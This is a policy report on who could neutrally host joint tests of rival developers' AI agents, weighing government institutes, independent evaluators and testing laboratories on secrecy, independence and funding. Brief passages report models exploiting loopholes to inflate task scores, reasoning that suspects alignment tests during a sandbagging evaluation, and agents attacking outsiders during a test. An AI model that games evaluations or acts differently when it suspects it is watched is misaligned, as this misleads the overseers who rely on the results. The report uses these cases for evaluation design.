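A government host has one legal advantage over a consortium. The Supreme Court held in *US Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that federal agencies can't be liable under antitrust law, so CAISI wouldn't risk a fine like AC-Treuhand's for passing information between competitors. The developers would still be liable for how they used the information.

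### Is a government neutral between companies?

CAISI sells no AI agents, so it meets the definition of a neutral host. But the government it belongs to buys AI, restricts its export and punishes companies that break the law. A developer whose agent did badly in a joint test could have more to fear from CAISI than from a rival.

The government can act quickly on AI models, including through the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. In June 2026, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, the department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees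 that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

A developer might feel pressure to join a government trial and to accept terms that it would refuse from a private host. Lawyers at Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*) warn of similar pressure to join the voluntary framework, because companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. This pressure may exist even if, formally, the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, as a White House official quoted in Quartz (2026) said.

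Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of a government host's neutrality. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2-1, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

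The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so under the June order an official of the department that blacklisted Anthropic decides whether Anthropic's models are "covered". Anthropic could reasonably doubt the NSA's neutrality in a dispute over a result, although nothing suggests that the NSA has treated the company's models unfairly.

Parts of the government can also disagree with each other. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use new Anthropic models. Anthropic kept working with the government on releases while fighting it in court. This is some evidence that a developer can trust a government's testers while distrusting other officials, although Anthropic may have felt it had little choice.

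The most important question is whether the testers can keep results from the rest of the government. A trial agreement could forbid CAISI from passing individual results to officials who buy AI or control its export, with an exception for serious dangers. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because CAISI currently invites evaluators from across the government.

### Is it neutral between countries?

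The British institute, UK AISI, would be the obvious alternative. Since 2023, leading developers have let it test their models before release, and it has no authority over American export controls or contracts. But its access to models depends partly on the US government.

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations but not to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official explanation,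 "Because they're American companies", and reports that the White House also wanted to secure US systems first.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had since changed its mind. The Straits Times carried Reuters' summary, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which said the White House and the two companies hadn't immediately commented. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests on OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't switch those off, so OpenAI must have cooperated, though perhaps only after the models were released.

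The request was sensible, because a model that is good at finding security holes endangers anyone who hasn't patched them, and any government would want to patch its own systems first. But a trial can't depend on permission that may be unavailable for a month. If five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had been due to meet in London that September, those two would have had to drop out, and the other three could have filled only 9 of the 25 cells in the table.

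The relay arrangement might avoid part of this problem. If each developer runs its own agent, UK AISI receives messages but never holds the models. It is unclear whether the US government would accept that distinction, because the framework's text is secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody outside the process knows whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

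CAISI would have similar trouble attracting foreign developers. NIST writes that its agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A Chinese or French company that entered an unreleased agent would give useful intelligence to an office with that task. All five companies with known agreements are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. CAISI could test many of the most important pairings, such as Claude with GPT or Gemini, but it would probably have to use the published versions of Qwen and Kimi.

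### The international network's joint tests

Several governments could host a trial together, which would make it harder for any one of them to control access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has practised joint testing. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first two exercises tested how well institutes could reproduce each other's results, including in different languages. They used models with published weights, so nobody had to keep the models confidential.

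The third exercise, in July 2025, was the first to involve agents. Singapore's institute led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The report on the exercise doesn't list the United States, which had helped to found the network, as a participant.

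The institutes gave the agents tasks from public benchmarks and let them use simulated tools. In the first half, they also translated tasks into several languages and compared automatic grading with human judgement. In the second, they studied how choices such as the number of attempts affect a measured score. The report is mostly about these methods and doesn't rank the models. One of its lessons is that evaluators have to read what an agent did and not just check the outcome, because an agent can reach a safe result by accident, for instance by failing to work out how to use a tool.

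The same lesson applies to cross-play. Two agents that never complete an order also never pay a fraudulent invoice, so they would get a perfect safety score if it were based only on the outcome.

"Joint" here means that several governments tested the same models. The agents of different developers didn't interact, and the institutes used public benchmarks, so they had no test items to hide from each other. Still, the network has dealt with the problem of getting people with different habits to run and score a test in the same way, which five rival developers would also face. It could draft the common test plan even if another organisation ran the trial.

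Singapore's institute also has some experience of protecting secrets, from Google DeepMind's enclave pilot.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require developers to cooperate. Since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an API or even to the source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also supervise an agent if the same company built the agent and its underlying model.

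The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The office can therefore make demands of OpenAI and Alibaba on the same terms, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do.

But these powers help little with unreleased agents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. The office could probably evaluate two released agents and have them interact if it was investigating a serious risk, but it has no clear power to make two companies submit unreleased ones. A developer might also hesitate to volunteer, since a fault found in the trial could later become evidence against it. EU law requires the office to protect trade secrets, but that doesn't stop it from using what it learns to enforce the Act.

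The AI Office is therefore better placed to follow up on a trial than to host one. If a private trial found a clash that the developers refused to fix, the office could investigate once both agents were on the European market.

### Staff and independence

NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for testing, research and best practice on commercial AI. That mandate is broad enough to cover ordinary cross-play, such as the sales-tax test, though the June order is not. It is less clear whether CAISI could run such tests and publish the results.

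CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the Associated Press reported on the office under what appears to be a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the division's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

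Each of these would weaken a trial. A tiny staff could run the pairings, since software does most of that work, but would struggle to read hundreds of failed transcripts and explain them to five companies in the weeks before a launch. If the host publishes nothing, customers benefit only from whatever the developers choose to fix. And if staff answer to the White House, even informally, the developers can't be sure their results will stay with the testers.

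Classified testing protects the models well, but engineers without security clearances couldn't see the results, and they might be the ones who have to repair the agent. A government trial should therefore run only the dangerous tests, such as attacks on computer networks, in a classified setting and keep the ordinary ones unclassified.

UK AISI looks stronger on capacity. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and it still publishes its findings. It has also tested rival developers' agents in a single environment, though in July 2026 it took three days to notice that some of the agents were attacking outsiders. Its main weakness is that another government can interrupt its access to models.

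Congress could improve CAISI's position. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the office in law and authorise its funding. A statute could give the director a fixed term and require the office to publish totals from any trial it hosts. It could also forbid officials to use a company's results against it in contract decisions. An agreement between CAISI and a developer probably couldn't guarantee that across the whole government.

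## Could an independent laboratory be the host?

Independent evaluators don't sell agents and, unlike governments, can't restrict a developer's exports or contracts. Some already work with unreleased models from more than one company. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete by itself. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. In their published work, they test one developer's models at a time, so a cross-play trial would be new to them.

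### What evaluators get before a release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside evaluators early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and some of the company's own test results. Groups that tested for cyberattack and biology risks used models both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning traces. Where necessary, OpenAI kept no record of the evaluators' queries, which helps keep test questions secret. In a joint trial, every developer would have to promise not to record queries.

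OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. It gives two examples of how a score alone can mislead. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting loopholes. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, and the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. An agent that suspects a trial might treat its partner better than it would in real use, so someone at the host should read the traces.

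An agent's results also depend on how much computing it uses. In one set of cyberattack tests by UK AISI, letting models use ten times as many tokens improved their performance by up to 59%. A host should therefore set the same token limit for every agent, or a developer could make its agent look like a better partner just by letting it use more tokens. The host should still let each agent run in its own scaffold.

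OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how long evaluators get. Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside tests often used the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times. A cross-play trial on that schedule might find a fault too late for the developer to retrain the model.

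Developers also limit what evaluators see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's members, favours giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they have demonstrated good security. In the report, outside assessors check a developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Cross-play would count as a different method, though the report covers only assessments of one developer's model at a time.

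Independent evaluators have gained more access since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed them with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

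Apollo argues that evaluators need to be embedded because problems like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in arise long before the final checkpoint. Embedded staff could also learn early when an agent will be ready, which would make a joint trial easier to schedule. But they would see far more of each company than the trial requires.

### Which level of audit a trial needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which took part in Google DeepMind's enclave pilot.

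| Level | Length | Access to the company's systems | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, reasoning traces, some safeguards on or off | most of what the company tells it | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | months | some internal workings of key systems, samples of logs | that the sampled areas are typical and nobody is deceiving it | $1 million or more |
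| AAL-3 | years | the internal workings of all models, continuous monitoring | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | continuous | tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | very little | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable at once and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. The two highest levels still need research.

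The levels rate audits of a single company, so none of them exactly fits a cross-play trial. AAL-1 access is enough if the trial is only meant to find faults for the developers to repair. The host needs API access to each agent for a few weeks and the traces of failed runs. Developers have little reason to substitute a different model in a confidential trial.

If the host also publishes which pairings passed, it needs the AAL-2 check that the company is selling the model the host tested. Auditors could check this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the one on sale. The rest of AAL-2, such as interviews about how the company makes decisions, would reveal more secrets without helping to explain why two agents clash. The higher levels are designed to catch problems such as hidden training runs, which have little to do with cross-play.

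The AAL-1 independence rules require little more than a standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for staff and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. A host should meet the AAL-2 independence rules even if it has only AAL-1 access, because favouring one of five developers would harm the other four.

Results would also go out of date faster than those of an ordinary audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the exact version and setting the evaluator examined. A cross-play result depends on two products, so it goes out of date when either one changes. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of making an important change to its agent in any month, independently of the others. After one month, a self-play result has a 70% chance of still being current, a result for a pair has a 49% chance (0.7²), and the whole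 five-developer table has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). The host should therefore date every cell separately.

### A university laboratory that tests rivals' products

The University of New Hampshire InterOperability Laboratory has tested competing companies' network equipment since 1988. That year, the university's computing centre found that two vendors' products didn't work together because of a difference between the draft and final versions of a standard. The centre brought the vendors together to fix the problem.

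UNH-IOL, as the laboratory is known, is a non-profit funded entirely by industry. It reports that it has more than 20 consortia, groups of companies that share its testing services. More than 100 students work there alongside full-time staff. An undated article from the University of New Hampshire reports that students do the vast majority of the testing and that the laboratory worked with 183 companies in one year. Its partners have included Apple, Google and Microsoft. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Did Your Computer Connect To The Internet Today?* (2013) explains that the students are valuable partly because no one company employs them.

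UNH-IOL's *Usage Agreement Document* (2018) sets out how the laboratory keeps rivals apart. Suppose a company brings in an unreleased router:

1. The company chooses "private participation", which keeps the router out of the test bed, the laboratory's collection of members' products.
2. The laboratory's own staff, mostly students, test the router against products in the test bed.
3. Only university employees can enter the room where the products are. A member can reach another member's product only through a network connection that the owner has specified.
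4. The company receives the results. It may publish its own, but not negative information about another company unless both have agreed in writing.
5. Once the router is on sale, the company leaves one at the laboratory for at least 18 months so that others can test against it.

Members also promise not to take apart or reverse engineer one another's prototypes.

An organization hosting agent trials could copy most of this, but step 5 would be difficult. The router test bed is in the laboratory, so the maker of an older router doesn't receive what a rival's prototype sends to that router. If a prototype agent were tested against Claude or GPT through an ordinary account, the developer of that model would receive what the prototype sent. To match the New Hampshire arrangement, developers would have to leave their released agents with the host, perhaps inside enclaves, which is easy only for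 models with published weights.

Two prototypes wouldn't meet this way, but they could at one of the laboratory's plugfests, where each company operates its own product.

Under its agreement, the laboratory "can offer no guarantee for the protection of sensitive information", and members' duty of secrecy ends at most five years after the last disclosure. Companies that want more protection can keep a product out of the test bed. However, A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) lists a set of internet-protocol tests for which the laboratory is accredited until October 2027. A university can therefore meet the standard that phone-testing laboratories follow, at least for tests with well-defined methods.

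A university host would have to decide whether a trial was a testing service or research. The University System of New Hampshire's *Openness, Access, and Participation in Research and Scholarly Activities* allows confidentiality agreements for sponsored research only if they don't restrict the dissemination of results. The laboratory already gives its members confidential reports, which suggests the university treats its testing differently. Cross-play between unreleased agents would look much more like research, and the academics running it would probably want to publish.

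### One host with several rivals' secrets

METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company has decided to trust METR with its own secrets, but may not have agreed to rely on people who also know its rival's. Information could leak without anyone being dishonest. An evaluator who had read how one developer's agent plans long jobs might suggest a similar approach to a rival without remembering where the idea came from. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that companies that share auditors may worry about such spillovers.

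A cross-play host has to combine information from rival developers, whereas an evaluator with separate clients can try to keep it apart. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published show that existing agreements don't allow for that combination. They treat everything an unreleased model writes as OpenAI's confidential information, which the evaluator may use only in its work for OpenAI and may not disclose to others. Under those terms, a host would need OpenAI's permission to pass even the first offer from OpenAI's agent to Claude. The developers would need a joint agreement, as they would with any other host.

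Separate teams could limit how much any one person knows. In the sales-tax example, the host could have one team for each developer and a team of referees:

1. Team A can read the reasoning traces and scaffold of A's agent, and team C can read those of C's. Neither team can see the other's material.
2. The referees see only the messages and the two sets of books. They notice that the totals differ by $384.
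3. The referees ask both teams how their agent treats tax, and get different answers.
4. The referees write one explanation for both developers, without quoting any traces.
5. Each team checks the explanation for secrets before it goes out.

This would also let the host use A's reasoning traces to help C without showing C the traces. Companies planning a merger use clean teams in a similar way.

An independent laboratory may find it hard to staff the trial, even with a small team. Two people for each of five developers and two referees would make 12. Giving each developer a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 30 people before counting the referees, but a trial team has a narrower job because it reads only failed runs. Even 12 suitable people may be hard to find, since the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments.

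Separating the teams also fails when a fault is so subtle that someone has to compare both agents' reasoning line by line. The two developers could name one person to read both sets of traces on a guarded computer and write the explanation. The host's managers should see only totals, because a manager who saw the details from both teams would undo the separation.

#### Staff who change sides

At the New Hampshire laboratory, companies often hire the students who test their products. One student told the university that companies she had worked with for years were asking about her plans. The laboratory advertises such hiring as a benefit of membership, and it seems to do little harm when the students' main expertise is in public standards. An AI developer would be much more worried if a rival hired someone who had just read its agent's reasoning.

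*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that developers' own employees may be a greater risk than outside auditors, because companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This argument is stronger for an auditor of one company than for a host, whose referees may know the weaknesses of all four rivals of any developer they later join. An engineer who changes companies takes one developer's secrets. Using a separate team for each developer would reduce the host's risk to roughly that level.

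Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A period of a few months would outlast most secrets about a coming launch, but knowledge of how a scaffold works would stay sensitive for longer. These periods may be hard to enforce in California, which voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. The developers could instead promise not to hire the host's staff for a while, but such agreements between employers can break antitrust law. Any such promise should cover only people who saw confidential material and last no longer than the trial's secrecy requires.

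Personal ties are harder to regulate than jobs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, and in a field this small almost anyone with enough expertise will know people at the developers. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

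In a joint trial, the host's ties to developers matter more when they are unequal. If the referees' friends all worked at A, the other four developers would doubt every close decision between A's agent and theirs. The host should publish its staff's connections to each developer and let participants object to particular referees before anyone sees a result.

#### Security

Separate teams don't protect against a thief if they all keep their files on the same system. Each team could instead work on its assigned developer's premises and equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. A's reasoning traces would then stay with A, and a break-in at the host would expose messages, scores and failure reports but no traces. However, A could watch what the team working there looked up, so the host should keep its test items and the referees' files on its own machines.

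The host would also need to be careful about what it asks for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that some measurements of a model's internal activity can let an outsider reconstruct its weights, even if the developer withholds them. A trial can avoid this danger by using only messages and written reasoning.

A small laboratory probably couldn't guard weights as well as their developers can. This is a good reason for an independent host to start with the relay arrangement, in which every developer runs its own agent.

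#### Liability

The New Hampshire laboratory accepts no liability for damages, including a member's loss of intellectual property. Its members presumably accept this because they can keep their most sensitive products out of the test bed. AI developers would have more to lose and would want a host that could pay for its mistakes. But 300 companies paid the New Hampshire laboratory a combined $8 million in 2013, and a host with that income could never compensate a developer for stolen weights.

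Brundage and colleagues warn that heavy liability could make auditors turn down the riskiest systems, where their work is most useful. A company might sue over an honest result that damaged its reputation. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices. This protection needn't cover a host that is careless with secrets, since they also list liability for breaches of confidence among the safeguards that auditors should accept.

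A trial agreement could therefore bar lawsuits over honestly reported results, make the host liable for careless leaks up to the limit of its insurance, and set no limit on its liability for deliberate ones. A developer whose secret reached a rival could also sue the rival if it knew, or should have known, that the secret was stolen. The rival would be much better able to pay than the host.

### Who would check the host?

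Developers can't check for themselves whether the host keeps its teams' information separate, because they would see one another's secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a non-profit, and government would have final approval over its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation, and might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the results agree. To keep any one government from capturing it, several governments could appoint its board members, and much of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

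No such body exists for AI yet, although some American states have begun to vet evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 under which an organisation can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use a designated evaluator. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five evaluators. A designation would help developers choose a host, but it would give them little assurance that their confidential information would be kept from rivals unless the state also checked how the evaluator separates competing clients.

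That check will soon matter even without cross-play. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and there are so few qualified auditors that rivals will probably share them. An oversight body could start by testing the separation between teams directly, giving one team a harmless made-up secret and then looking for it in the other teams' files.

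## Who pays, and does the payer influence the result?

A host can keep developers' secrets and still bias its findings in favor of whoever pays it. In product testing, a company usually chooses and pays the tester of its own product, an arrangement called vendor-pays.

Suppose developer A can hire either of two laboratories to test its agent, and one is more lenient. The lenient laboratory can help A pass without forging anything, by choosing easier tasks, rerunning a failed order until it succeeds, or blaming the other agent for a misunderstanding. If A wants a pass to show its customers, it has a reason to hire that laboratory, and the stricter one loses the contract. Even if no developer asks for a favour, laboratories will soon notice which of them gets hired again.

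### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

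On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the prices suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

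The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
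4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to file such a report, a drop of 23 percentage points to about 6%. About six months after the last audit, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution the most.

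Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new terms. So the improvement came from the terms, not from hiring auditors who were more honest.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win customers. This is plausible but untested by the experiment. The results also come from one industry-heavy state, although the paper cites similar evidence from finance. That evidence compares two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

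A host of agent trials could copy all four changes. An oversight body could draw the host by lot from the qualified laboratories, though there may be only two or three. The developers could pay into a pool. A second laboratory could then rerun 20% of the five-developer table, or five of its 25 cells, without the host knowing in advance which ones. If the host had shaded all eight of A's cross-play results, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be

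1 − C(17,5)/C(25,5) = 88%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cells from n.

The second laboratory's scores wouldn't match the host's exactly, because agents behave differently from run to run. With 20 tasks and 50 runs of each, a cross-play cell contains 1,000 runs. If a pair of agents really succeeds 90% of the time, two honest laboratories would rarely differ by more than about three percentage points. The host's bonus could depend on staying within that margin.

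Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. Developers will also know the dates of a trial, so some re-checks should take place after launch, through ordinary customer accounts and without notice.

### Copied reports from a radio laboratory

Telecom testing had its own example in 2026 in SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. It had supplied test reports for about 300 applications since the FCC recognised it in 2021. It was accredited by A2LA, which also accredits the New Hampshire laboratory.

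In March 2026 the FCC asked SLG-CPC why some of its reports contained the same data for different products. According to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), the laboratory didn't dispute the duplication. It listed 21 more approvals that relied on identical reports and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures" by its staff. On June 9 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw its recognition.

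The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) lists 33 affected device approvals. Three appear twice, so the list covers 30 different devices, or about a tenth of the laboratory's applications. Five devices in one group have five different company codes, so the laboratory was probably not doing a favour for a single manufacturer.

The FCC's findings are tentative, and it doesn't appear to have issued a final order. It also hasn't said whether any customer knew about the copying. Reusing old data saves the cost of a test, much as Gujarat's auditors saved money by not taking readings, so SLG-CPC may have cheated its customers as well as the regulator.

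Neither accreditation nor the certification bodies that reviewed the applications prevented this. The FCC could compare the reports because it holds them in one database. The host of a confidential trial wouldn't publish such a database, so an oversight body should have the right to search the host's raw logs. Copied runs would be fairly easy to spot, since two agents rarely have the same long conversation twice.

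### Who may own a laboratory

Most of the laboratories that the FCC has recently removed or refused were excluded because of who owns them. Rules it adopted in May 2025 bar a laboratory if a "prohibited entity" owns 10% or more of it, has the power to decide important matters for it, or supplies most of its money. Prohibited entities include the Chinese government and companies on several national-security lists. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) also requires laboratories, certification bodies and the organisations that accredit laboratories to report every owner with a stake of 5% or more.

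By June 2026 the FCC had refused or removed 23 laboratories under these rules. One was CTTL in Beijing, which had contributed to thousands of approvals since 2007 and belongs to an institute under a Chinese ministry. In its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), the FCC didn't accuse CTTL of any false test. CTTL objected that the decision was political and that nobody had shown any problem with its work. The FCC replied that it had already settled the policy when it adopted the rules, and that CTTL admitted being state-owned.

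A harder case followed in Shenzhen, where SGS, a Swiss testing company, owned 85% of a laboratory and a Chinese state-owned company owned the other 15%. The laboratory argued that its minority owner had no control over its work, since SGS appointed seven of the ten directors and the general manager. But the FCC pointed out in its July 2026 order that the state-owned company appointed the chairman. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the FCC withdrew recognition on November 13 because the stake exceeded 10%. That withdrawal brings the total to at least 24.

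In October the FCC went further and voted to bar, from December 2028, all laboratories in countries that don't accept American laboratories on equal terms. This will be a major change, because laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the laboratories see confidential information about products "often months before the devices enter the market" and could steal intellectual property.

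SLG-CPC and CTTL show two different dangers. A laboratory that copies reports gives its customers passes they haven't earned. A laboratory under a foreign state's control might test every product accurately and still give the products' secrets to that government. Paying laboratories from a central pool addresses only the first danger, and limiting who can own them addresses only the second. The FCC didn't accuse SLG-CPC, for example, of having a prohibited owner.

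A host for agent trials needs both a disclosure rule and a cap on ownership. It could use the FCC's thresholds, reporting any stake of 5% or more and refusing any investment that would bring a developer's holding to 10%. Both rules should count indirect holdings. For example, a host partly owned by Google would have ties to two of the developers it was judging, because Google also has a stake in Anthropic.

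### When vendor-pays works

Most laboratories paid by the companies they test are probably honest. A laboratory that loses its accreditation loses all its customers, so it would be foolish to risk that for one of them. Some customers also want accurate results. A phone maker, for example, may have to withdraw a phone that ships with a faulty radio. Gujarat plants had less reason to want accurate pollution results, because the people harmed mostly lived outside the plants.

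The fewer customers a laboratory has, the stronger its financial incentive to shade a result for one of them. Suppose a laboratory has n equally large customers. Shading a result keeps one customer for another year, which is worth 1/n of the laboratory's annual income. If someone exposes it, it loses the whole year's income. Cheating therefore pays only if the chance of exposure is below 1/n, which is about 0.3% for a laboratory with 300 customers and 20% for a host whose only customers are five developers. The calculation leaves out fines and ordinary honesty, but it shows why a business model that keeps a large radio laboratory honest might fail for a small host.

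Checks on products after launch also help. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) mentions that certification bodies retest samples at a rate of 5%. However, these checks measure the device and not the laboratory's work, so a speaker that happened to meet the limits would pass even if its original test report was a copy.

The FCC evidently considers the current checks too weak. In its 2026 order, it calls for revised sampling procedures, promises to publish significant violations, and warns that laboratories can be liable for false results. Laboratories must also disclose how many people do the testing and where. The order also includes a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations because, as the Justice Department pointed out, business relationships can discourage companies from complaining. A host's employees should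 have a similar channel that bypasses its managers.

Gujarat certified its auditors and could remove them, yet more than a quarter of audits were false. The regulator didn't trust the audits and mostly gave them only a formal review, so auditors had little to fear. Having vendors pay for their own tests is therefore most dangerous when nobody repeats the tester's work.

The danger also grows once a host publishes which pairings passed, because a developer then has something to buy.

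Rival developers partly check each other. If the host unfairly blamed C's agent for a clash with A's, C's engineers would have their own copy of the messages and could object. But the rivals all benefit from good overall results. If all five developers want to advertise that their agents work well together, none of them will complain that the tasks were too easy. This is another reason for outsiders to approve the test plan, and for some of the money to come from people who would suffer if the agents failed.

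### Ways to fund a trial

| Source of money | Existing example | How it could distort a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per test | radio laboratories | developers choose a lenient host, or only the pairings they expect to pass |
| Membership dues | the New Hampshire laboratory | large payers may gain more say over the tests |
| Equal levy into a pool | none known for AI agents | members may favour easy tests for everyone |
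| Public budget | CAISI and UK AISI | officials may interfere or cut the money |
| Philanthropy | AVERI | donors may have their own aims or lose interest |
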